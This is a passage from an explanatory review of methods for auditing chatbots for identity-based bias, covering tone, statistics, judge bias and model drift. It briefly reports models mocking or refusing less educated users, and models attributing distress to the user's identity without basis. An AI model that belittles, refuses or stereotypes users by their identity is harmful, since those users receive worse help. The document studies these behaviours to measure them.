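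*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, found a difference that an empathy score would probably miss. The study added an opening sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight" to about 1,300 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other distress. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, replied to each version. The rates at which models recognised suicide risk and provided crisis contacts differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities.

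The explanations for the distress differed more. On the self-harm posts, Gemini attributed the distress to the user's identity, with no basis in the post, in 8.7% of replies to marginalised users and 0.3% of replies to majority users. Qwen's figures were 8.9% and 0.2%. The other four models showed much smaller differences, and one of them almost never did this. Immigrants received such explanations most often, in 34% of Gemini's replies to them on those posts. In one pair of replies, adding "I'm an immigrant" to the start of the post changed "financial worries" to "your immigration status", although the user had described worries about rent and none about immigration.

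As with other tests that state identity outright, these rates may overstate what happens when identity comes up in passing. Still, the models rarely attributed a user's distress to being a student or a teacher. GPT-5-nano identified the unsupported explanations, and one of the researchers agreed with its labels on 49 of 50 sampled replies. Empathy scales give credit for interpreting a person's feelings, so a reply that invents an explanation could score higher than one that doesn't.

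Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, tested version 5.3 in the ChatGPT app on 50 real counselling questions and found a similar pattern. ChatGPT mentioned the user's identity in 39 cases when the user was LGBTQIA+ and in 2 when the user was straight. The researchers judged the attention to identity unnecessary in 9 of the LGBTQIA+ cases and none of the straight ones. They counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of three attempts, which raises the rates for both groups. The practical advice was broadly the same, with one clear exception: a lesbian mother who asked how to help her severely depressed daughter got reassurance in all three attempts, and ChatGPT offered practical strategies only if she asked again.

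### Is the evidence on tone as strong as the evidence on accuracy?

There is good evidence that a chatbot's tone can change with the user's identity. The support test by Goel and colleagues used matched requests, with more than 40,000 replies from each model, and tested newer models than most of the accuracy studies. OpenAI's study of user names also found slightly simpler language in replies to users with women's names, across 100,000 requests.

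The evidence that these changes harm anyone is much weaker. For most differences in tone, researchers have measured the text but not its effect on the user. A wrong answer to a science question is worse for any user, but a simpler or warmer answer may be better for some readers and worse for others. Claude 3 Opus's mocking refusals to less educated users are an exception, because hardly anyone would want them.

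### When does adapting the tone patronise?

Simpler language helps if the user understands more and loses nothing important. Older adults, for example, may find it harder to work out unfamiliar words from context, according to research cited in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025). A chatbot could help them by explaining a technical term while keeping the technical point.

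*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) found that answers contained less technical content when users disclosed a disability, especially in physics, mathematics and art. This loss of content was greater than the change in tone. The loss was also larger when the disability came up earlier in the conversation than when it appeared in a short line before the question. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that models simplify the ideas when only the formatting needs to be more accessible.

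People within a group also disagree about adapted answers. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic participants compared advice that models wrote with and without being told the user was autistic. Many liked the adapted advice because it was more specific. Others found it stereotyped or cold, and one felt it seemed to "imply the person is broken". Another noticed that the models praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. More direct wording may suit some autistic users, but that doesn't justify advising them to hide who they are.

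Reactions to dialect are mixed too. Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) judged model-written African American English as authentic as transcribed interviews, and not mocking. But participants in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) generally preferred a chatbot that used standard English to one that used African American English, and relied on it more, although they found it less warm and authentic. Between Queer slang and standard English, there was no clear favourite. Users may therefore find one chatbot warmer but another more useful.

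Researchers could test whether an adaptation helps by randomly giving members of the group it is meant for either the standard answer or the adapted one, without saying which. They would then measure whether users understood the answer, felt respected and could act on the advice. A simpler answer would be helpful if it improved understanding and users didn't mind it, but patronising if they understood it no better than the standard one and felt talked down to. The researchers would also need to report how much individuals differed, because an adaptation that most autistic users like could still insult a large minority. A setting that lets each person choose a style would serve that minority better than a guess based on the group.

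## How can a real difference be told from chance and scoring error?

Many of the gaps found so far are only a few points wide. A gap that small may come from the user's name or dialect, but it may also come from the model's random choice of words, the particular names in the test, or mistakes by the judge. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random wording but doesn't correct for a poor choice of names or a biased judge.

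### How large a gap does chance produce?

A tester can measure chance with a null comparison, in which the two sides don't differ in the trait under study. The simplest way is to send the same request under the same name twice and count how often the answer changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 invented cases, unchanged, ten times each through a medical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

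Repeating the same request gives a baseline for judging how often a new name changes the answer, as do the reworded prompts that Yang and colleagues used. Setting the temperature to zero stopped answers from varying between repeats in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. Answers from a model they reached through an online service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Testers therefore need to measure this rate on the system they are testing, with the same settings they use for the test.

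Repeating a request shows only the model's randomness. Individual names add further variation, so a test with names also needs a null comparison between two sets of names from one group. Suppose a tester plans to compare 50 women's names with 50 men's names. She can take 100 women's names, split them at random into two sets of 50, and calculate the gap between the sets. If 200 out of 1,000 such splits give a gap of at least 2 points, a 2-point gap between women and men is weak evidence of a real difference. The sets must be as large as those in the real comparison, because smaller sets tend to produce larger gaps by chance.

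*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind in its test of job, loan and medical applications. In some of the rankings, all the names signalled the same race and gender, and the researchers divided the names into made-up groups.

A formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues shows why counting changed answers can miss a gap. If p and q are the chances of a "yes" under two names:

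share of answers that differ between names = average share that differ when the name stays the same + (p − q)²

Suppose a model advises Emily to see a doctor 50% of the time and Lakisha 60% of the time. If the same request is sent twice under the same name, the advice differs 50% of the time for Emily and 48% for Lakisha, or 49% on average. If it is sent once under each name, the advice differs 50% of the time, so the 10-point gap between the names raises how often the advice differs by only one point.

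The direction of the changes is much more informative. If the tester sends each of 1,000 requests once as Lakisha and once as Emily, about 300 will get a "yes" only for Lakisha and about 200 only for Emily. If the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 100,000 tests.

The null comparison also has to match the real one. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews had models rate patients' pain, and gave most runs a seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices. When they changed only the seed, Ministral 3 14B gave a different rating 35.4% of the time. When they kept the seed and changed the patient's name, the rating differed 5.5% of the time. These figures can't be compared, because the seed varied only in the first case.

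### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose a model answers about 80% of questions correctly and a tester wants to detect a gap of 2 points. By convention, the test should have a 5% significance level, which means that it reports a gap only 5% of the time when none exists. It should also have 80% power, which means that it detects a real gap of this size 80% of the time. If every answer is independent of the others:

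answers per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,300

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a 1-point gap takes four times as many answers as detecting a 2-point gap.

Answers given under the same name aren't fully independent. If a model has an odd association with "Greg", all of Greg's answers share it. The correlation within names measures this likeness on a scale where 0 means none. To allow for it, the tester multiplies the number of answers by:

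1 + (answers per name − 1) × correlation within names

With 100 answers per name and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98, so the tester now needs about 18,700 answers per group, spread over 187 names.

The 0.02 figure is only an example, and a tester should estimate the correlation in a small trial. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, names from the same group got almost identical results, and leaving out any one of the 40 names barely changed the main findings.

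Pairing by prompt works in the tester's favour. If she sends each question under both names and compares the two answers, differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The number of pairs depends on how often only one of the two answers is correct:

pairs = 7.85 × (share of pairs with only one correct answer − gap²) ÷ gap²

If the two answers in each pair were independent, exactly one would be correct in 32% of pairs, and the test would again need about 6,300 answers per group. But a model usually gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, whoever asks, so the share is usually lower. If it is 10%, about 1,950 pairs are enough.

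Repeating a few requests can't replace testing a varied set. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the agent's inconsistency at 13.6% in an early trial with only four cases, but later found 8.7% with 16. They therefore base their estimates of uncertainty on the number of cases, not the number of calls to the model.

### Why can't a few names stand for a group?

At 80% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.02 means that names from the same group typically differ from the group's average by almost 6 points. Asking more questions as Greg gives a better estimate for Greg, but not for other men. The table shows the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect under these assumptions, even with unlimited answers.

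| Names per group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 3.2 points |
| 126 | 2.0 points |

Young and Matthews found this problem with two White men's names. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of patients from the seven other groups 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, and never lower. It rated their pain only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A study that used only Greg Baker's name might have reported that the model rates White men's pain lower, but it would have found no such difference using only Todd Walsh's.

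Results vary less from one list of names to another when the lists are longer. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender, which may be one reason their three lists produced such similar results.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The test of career advice made so many comparisons that some were likely to look significant by chance. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value is below 0.05.

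Several methods correct for this by setting stricter limits. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the limit a little after each success, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share among all reported findings. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result along with all those with smaller p-values. With five comparisons, the methods can disagree:

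| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes |
| 0.012 | 0.010, fails | 0.0125, passes | 0.020, passes |
| 0.014 | 0.010, fails | 0.0167, passes | 0.030, passes |
| 0.030 | 0.010, fails | 0.025, fails | 0.040, passes |
| 0.200 | 0.010, fails | already stopped | 0.050, fails |

The tester also has to decide which comparisons to group together when correcting for multiple testing. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, some of them tested with several settings. Of these, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none stayed significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole set. When the researchers applied Holm's method to sets of seven comparisons, six results stayed significant. All six showed higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients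 than for White men. A tester who chose between these two analyses after seeing the results could report either bias or no bias.

Some tests are too small to detect a difference. Part of this study used only six cases, so the lowest p-value the researchers' method could produce was 0.031. With seven comparisons, Holm's method counts no gap as statistically significant unless at least one p-value is below about 0.007, so no gap in that part could have been significant, however large it was.

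### Small gaps, uncertain gaps and no gap

A statistically significant gap may be too small to matter. With a million independent answers per group and accuracy around 80%, a 0.2-point gap has a p-value of about 0.0004, yet it affects only one answer in 500. With 100 answers per group, a 10-point gap has a p-value of about 0.08 and isn't significant. But its 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the data don't rule out a large gap. Reports should give the size of the gap and its interval as well as the p-value.

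A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two groups get equally good answers. To support that claim, a tester needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, she chooses a margin, the largest gap she considers unimportant. She then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether it lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

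Suppose the margin, the smallest gap that matters, is 2 points and the measured gap is 0.3. With 6,500 independent answers per group, the confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 1.5, so any gap is probably smaller than 2 points. With 1,400 answers per group, it runs from −2.2 to 2.8. The measured gap isn't statistically significant in either case, but with the smaller sample the tester can't rule out a gap of 2 points or more.

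Vohra and Ravikiran based their equivalence margins on gaps reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. When models rated job applications from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names. The equivalence test put this advantage below 0.084, just inside the margin of 0.090. For rankings of job applicants, the original sample was too small to rule out a penalty as large as the margin, but the researchers ruled it out after collecting more data. They could not rule out such a penalty for rankings of loan applicants or patients.

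The study by Young and Matthews supports the conclusion that any gap in pain ratings was small, but not that patients had equal access to opioids. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point, and on cases written by a clinician, all but one of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. In their first experiment, with four models, they couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were offered strong opioids.

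A finding of equivalence also means little if the test could not have revealed a gap. In a trial run, each case included the patient's own pain score, and two models copied that number every time, so no difference between patients could appear. To guard against this, testers can use a positive control, in which they add a known gap to the data and check whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran measured 0.48 when they planted a gap of 0.50 in their rankings, but they could not distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero.

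### How can a judge create or hide a gap?

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls a model judge biased if its scores shift systematically when surface features change but the content doesn't. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists length, politeness and demographic cues among the features that can influence a judge, and *BiasScope* (2026) adds names mentioned in the answer.

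The reward model that Demir and colleagues used usually scored identical answers higher when the prompt contained "white" or "male". A tester who used this model as a judge would find a gap in scores even if every user got the same answer.

The table shows how such errors could affect a test of accuracy. The judge accepts most correct answers but also some wrong ones. Each cell gives the figure for group A first.

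| Result | True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | 80%, 80% | 95%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 78%, 74% |
| Hidden gap | 80%, 76% | 95%, 95% | 10%, 24% | 78%, 78% |
| Shrunken gap | 80%, 76% | 80%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 70%, 68% |

The false gap could arise if group B's answers are in a dialect that the judge scores less accurately. The judge's figure is then 78% for group A (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) and 74% for group B (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10). The hidden gap could arise if group B's answers are longer and more polite, so the judge misses more of their errors. In either case, collecting more answers would only make the wrong result look more certain.

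A judge with the same error rates for both groups still shrinks the measured gap, because it marks some good answers as bad and some bad answers as good. With the judge in the last row, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1 point, and detecting it takes about 33,000 independent answers per group instead of 6,300.

### Checking the judge

Hiding names and profiles from the judge, known as blinding, prevents many of these errors. If a user wrote in dialect, the tester can show the judge a standard English version of the question, although any dialect in the answer will still be visible. Sometimes the judge needs details about the user, for example to decide whether diet advice is safe. The tester can then pair identical answers with different user details, as Demir and colleagues did, and measure how much the scores change when they shouldn't.

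When a judge compares two answers, the tester should also swap their order, as OpenAI's researchers did. The models in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) preferred the first name in a pair so strongly that the researchers analysed what made them choose the second. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the estimates were too uncertain to say which effect was larger. Swapping cancels a preference for one position, but if a judge always picks the first answer, the result will be a tie whatever the quality of the answers. The tester should therefore report how often the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

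Using several judge models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of a bias they all share. High agreement between judges can also mislead. The three judges used by Demir and colleagues gave identical scores in 81% of ratings on prompts where group membership shouldn't matter, yet their chance-corrected agreement was low because most scores were near the top of the scale. Two judges that each gave the top mark to a random 90% of answers, and the same lower mark to the rest, would agree 82% of the time by chance.

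People therefore need to check a sample of the scores, and the tester should report the results separately for each group. In the false-gap example, the judge correctly scores 94% of group A's answers and 90% of group B's. Accuracy is high for both groups and would be 92% overall, but the judge's errors still create a false gap of 4 points. OpenAI's stereotype judge also agreed with people much more closely on gender than on Hispanic names.

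People can also check a sample of answers to correct the judge's figures. If the judge puts accuracy at 78% for group A and 74% for group B, and the sample shows that these figures are 2 and 6 points too low, the corrected accuracy is 80% for both. The sample has to be fairly large, since telling 94% agreement from 90% takes about 720 checked answers per group.

A reward model's accuracy can depend on dialect. Mire and colleagues tested one that was right 82% of the time on standard English and 75% on text converted to African American English. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, another model they tested correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that revealed the PIN, but it scored the revealing answer higher when the researchers converted the text. Chat models usually serve as judges, so these results from reward models don't show how large a typical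 judge's error would be. The correct choices also came from the original English version, and speakers of the dialect did not rate the converted answers.

### Do yes-or-no answers predict real conversations?

Some testers avoid needing a judge by requiring the chatbot to answer with "yes", "no" or a single number. These answers are easy to score, but they leave out explanations, warnings and tone. For example, two users may both get a "yes" when open-ended answers would have told only one of them what to do next.

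The answer options given to a model can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier ranking requests and asked what the requests were for. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the options, the models chose it for 74% of the requests in which all the names came from one group. When they answered in their own words, they described only 5% of these requests that way.

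In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether artificial tests predict bias in realistic tasks. In one artificial test, a model had to identify whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers had seven models write dozens of texts and counted how often the main character was a man or a woman. They calculated three measures for both kinds of test: distance from an even split, overall tilt towards men, and agreement with occupational stereotypes.

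Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Results also varied between the realistic tasks, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may not do well on language exercises. The experiment covered only older models and stereotypes about gender and work, and the texts were about fictional people rather than the user. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues warn that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks to judge real-world bias.

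Newer results are similar. In the study by Demir and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered all four fairness scores but improved the model's results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes.

Short answers can still be useful for some questions. Tonneau and colleagues required yes-or-no answers or salary figures, and their main conclusion was that results depend on the cue. They point out that studies with open-ended answers found the same, so the conclusion is probably not a product of the format. The size of a gap in "yes" answers is a less reliable guide to the size of the gap in free text.

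### Does the app behave like the programming interface?

Most researchers send requests through a programming interface (API), which lets a computer program use the model directly, but people who use a chatbot's app may get different answers from the same model. Tonneau and colleagues warn that an app can add its own system prompt, filter requests or edit the model's answers.

A model's settings can affect its answers more than a person's identity does. In the clinician-written cases tested by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated patients' pain 0.35 to 0.38 points higher with its reasoning mode on than with it off. That is about twice the largest difference between patient groups in any model on those cases. If an app turns reasoning on for some requests and the tester leaves it off, the tester is measuring a system that many users never use.

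Even through an API, repeated calls may not all reach the same system. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 calls to one online service at temperature zero and got back 48 different fingerprints, codes that identify the configuration that produced each answer.

To check whether API results carry over to the app, a tester can repeat some of the requests there, using accounts that differ only in the stored name. Collecting answers this way is slow, and a small sample can reveal only large gaps. With 200 independent answers per group and accuracy around 80%, the check would reliably detect only gaps of at least 11 percentage points.

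## Does a fairness audit still hold after the model changes?

People keep relying on a fairness audit after the test is over, but its results may no longer be accurate if the chatbot has changed. For example, a school that tests a chatbot in September may use it until the following summer, and the company behind the chatbot can change it several times before then.

### Two kinds of change

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines two kinds of drift and documents an example of each. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the answers change because the company changes how it runs the model. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter. In product drift, the name leads to a different model. For example, since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests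 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Businesses that use a model through an API choose it by name. An alias leads to whichever version the provider currently prefers, while a pinned name, usually with a date, should always lead to the same version. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI promised not to make changes to a pinned model that affect its outputs. By October 2026, according to Facchini, OpenAI's documentation said that the company's infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. A pinned name may therefore protect a business from product drift but not from version drift.

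### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). On 27 June, OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4" from the March version to the June one. Any business using the alias switched models automatically, which makes this a case of product drift. The table shows results for GPT-4.

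| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code: runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code: runs after removing surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the first version of the study, argued that the model's behaviour had changed but its abilities had not. It pointed out that the June model lost marks for putting extra text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was right. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and found that the June model's code was correct more often than the earlier model's.

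The first version of the study also tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The commentary reported a test on 500 numbers that weren't prime, in which the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime". Half the numbers in the revised study are prime, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%, and the June model scored 51.1%. The March model scored higher, but many of the non-primes in the revised study are easy ones, such as even numbers, which the commentary had left out. The June model also no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

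A change in a chatbot's behaviour matters in a fairness audit even if the model still has the underlying ability, because users get only the answers it gives. But a change in format can produce a false gap between groups if the scoring program rejects extra text and the model adds it more often for one group.

Many answers can also change while the average score changes little. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the June model corrected some old errors and made new ones. If the new errors came mostly in answers to one group, the gap between groups would change more than the average. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the user's identity, so their results can't show whether this happened. On the opinion survey, they did check how many answers changed by chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June,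 compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that the provider can point to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

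### Repeating a bias audit after a year

Facchini repeated a bias audit in which a model played a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app, and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested a woman or a man of White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

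These choices gave 216 founder profiles. Each run sent every profile to the model 25 times, making 5,400 calls. Facchini made 46 runs in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls.

This audit tests third-person fairness, because the user is the investor and the model is judging the founders. Audits of first-person fairness can also expire, because a person asking for career advice may be using the same model as the investor, and an update can change the answers to both. The size and direction of the biases don't carry over, so a model that gives more money to founders from Harvard won't necessarily give better answers to users from Harvard. Facchini tracked the preference for elite universities because the effect was large enough to track, but doesn't claim that it is unfair, since education isn't a protected attribute and an investor might have economic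 reasons to consider it.

A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same pinned name. The table shows four of the nine effects Facchini measured for GPT-4.1, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
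|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female and male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so the overall pattern of bias had very probably changed. It's much less clear which effects changed. If every call is treated as independent, the fall in the elite-university effect has a corrected p-value of 0.029. When Facchini allowed for the similarity between answers about the same founder name, that figure rose to 0.585, and no single change was significant. Even the largest change, the disappearance of the advantage for French names, had a corrected p-value of 0.131.

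A 2025 report that GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities would still have been right in 2026, but a report that it favoured French names might not have been. The direction of a large effect can stay the same even when its size changes, and findings of small effects are the least likely to hold.

The prompts were identical character for character, so they can't have caused the change. But the 2025 answers came without a record of which model produced them, and the only evidence that the requests went to GPT-4.1 is Facchini's code. Even if they did, the answers can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it without notice. Facchini also developed the hypotheses about drift after collecting the data from both Septembers, so a test planned in advance needs to confirm the result.

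### Five weeks later

In October 2026, Facchini repeated the September test on five models whose names had not changed. The table shows the elite-university effect and the p-value for the change in that effect, corrected and allowing for the names.

| Model | September | October | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
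| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.009 |

Only Claude's change was significant. The average advantage it gave elite founders nearly doubled in euros, from about €36,700 to about €71,100, but grew less in standard deviations because the amounts had also become more spread out. Facchini used the same program and settings both times, and Anthropic's service returned the same model name with every answer.

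The cause is unknown. Claude's October run was unusual because the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so something about the service may have changed partway through. Facchini repeated the test only once on each model and so can't tell whether Claude had changed for good or whether its results always vary this much.

GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved, but it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini therefore attributes the change to instability rather than drift. A single-day audit of a model like this is only a rough guide, even before any update.

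### What the replacements inherited

When a company retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor. Facchini compared four models with their successors and found that every successor still favoured founders from elite universities. But in each pair, the nine measured effects, taken together, had changed significantly.

| Company | Effect, old model | Effect, successor | Gap in euros, old model | Gap in euros, successor |
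|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

A bias can appear to grow or shrink depending on the unit used to measure it. Between Mistral's old and new models, the gap shrank slightly in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the amounts the new model offered varied much less. An auditor who compares two models should report both figures.

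Only the change in DeepSeek's elite-university effect was significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the elite-university advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an audit of those amounts alone would have shown a large improvement.

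The same could happen with users. Suppose an old model gives less educated users condescending answers and its successor refuses to answer many of their questions instead. The new model would appear to treat them better on a test that scores only the tone of the answers.

Facchini tested the old and new OpenAI models on the same day, but for the other three companies the old model's results were a year older than the new model's. This is an important weakness, because some of the difference for those three could come from changes in how the companies ran their models rather than from the replacement itself.

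Facchini also tested six models with six pitches, for products ranging from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. Founders from elite universities got significantly more money in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference appeared with all six pitches, but its size varied between them, by a factor of 2.7 for Mistral. An auditor who changes the test questions along with the model can't tell which change affected the result.

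### How much warning do companies give?

An organisation could plan a new audit if it knew when its model would change. Facchini reviewed the public documentation and terms of use from the five model developers and Together AI, the service that hosted the DeepSeek models. The table compares how much notice each one promises before retiring a generally available model with how much it gave for a model in the study.

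| Company | Promised notice | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large, 2024 version) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None retired |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks | Only the removal date is documented (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and in both the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company didn't say whether either reason applied. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can rewrite at any time. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, although large customers may have negotiated better terms. Facchini was the only person who classified the documents,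 with help from a language model, so nobody has measured whether a second reader would agree.

These notice periods apply to retirement, which is product drift. Version drift is harder to plan for because the companies that acknowledge it usually don't say when it happens. OpenAI's statement about infrastructure, for example, includes no dates. So a business could read every announcement and still miss the kind of change that may have affected GPT-4.1.

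### Facchini's proposals

Facchini suggests auditing families of models instead of single ones. If every model a company releases has the same bias, evidence about the family remains useful after any one model is gone. This approach works for the elite-university effect, which had the same direction in all 16 runs with the original pitch. It would work less well for many of the gaps between users, because a family audit can't produce a single result if the direction of the gap varies within the family. Fang and colleagues found that one model gave women worse emotional advice than men and another gave them better advice.

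The second proposal is to record the version behind every answer. Each response would include the name of the model the customer requested, the name of the model that answered, and a fingerprint of the system's configuration. The auditor would also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules. With this record, Facchini could have confirmed which model answered in 2025. The model name alone isn't enough, because Claude's results changed while the name returned with each answer stayed the same.

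Facchini also wants organisations to repeat an audit whenever the model changes, instead of waiting for a fixed date. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint would each trigger a new test. This is sensible for product drift, but an unannounced change wouldn't trigger a test, so an organisation also needs to run regular checks. Facchini recommends continuous auditing for this reason.

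### New York's one-year rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the previous year. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including its date.

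The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers can rely on an audit for one year after it was conducted. Its guidance doesn't shorten that period if the model behind the tool changes. Auditors normally use data from the tool's past use, and the city sets no limit on how far back the data may go. An audit could therefore combine results from before and after an update and describe neither version well.

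The law also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It applies only to tools that assess candidates, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that helps someone write a job application.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as Facchini describes it, requires a company that offers a system classed as high-risk to monitor that system for as long as it is in use. This suits changing models better than an annual audit does, but the company may have built its system on another firm's model. Facchini reads Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain, as leaving control of that model with its original developer, and says the Act sets no notice period for changes to it. The company may therefore have to monitor a system whose underlying model can change without warning.

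These monitoring duties apply only to high-risk uses. They don't cover even the venture screening in Facchini's investment test, because it isn't on the Act's list of those uses. An ordinary conversation with a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because the user asks about a salary or a symptom.

### Colorado in December 2026

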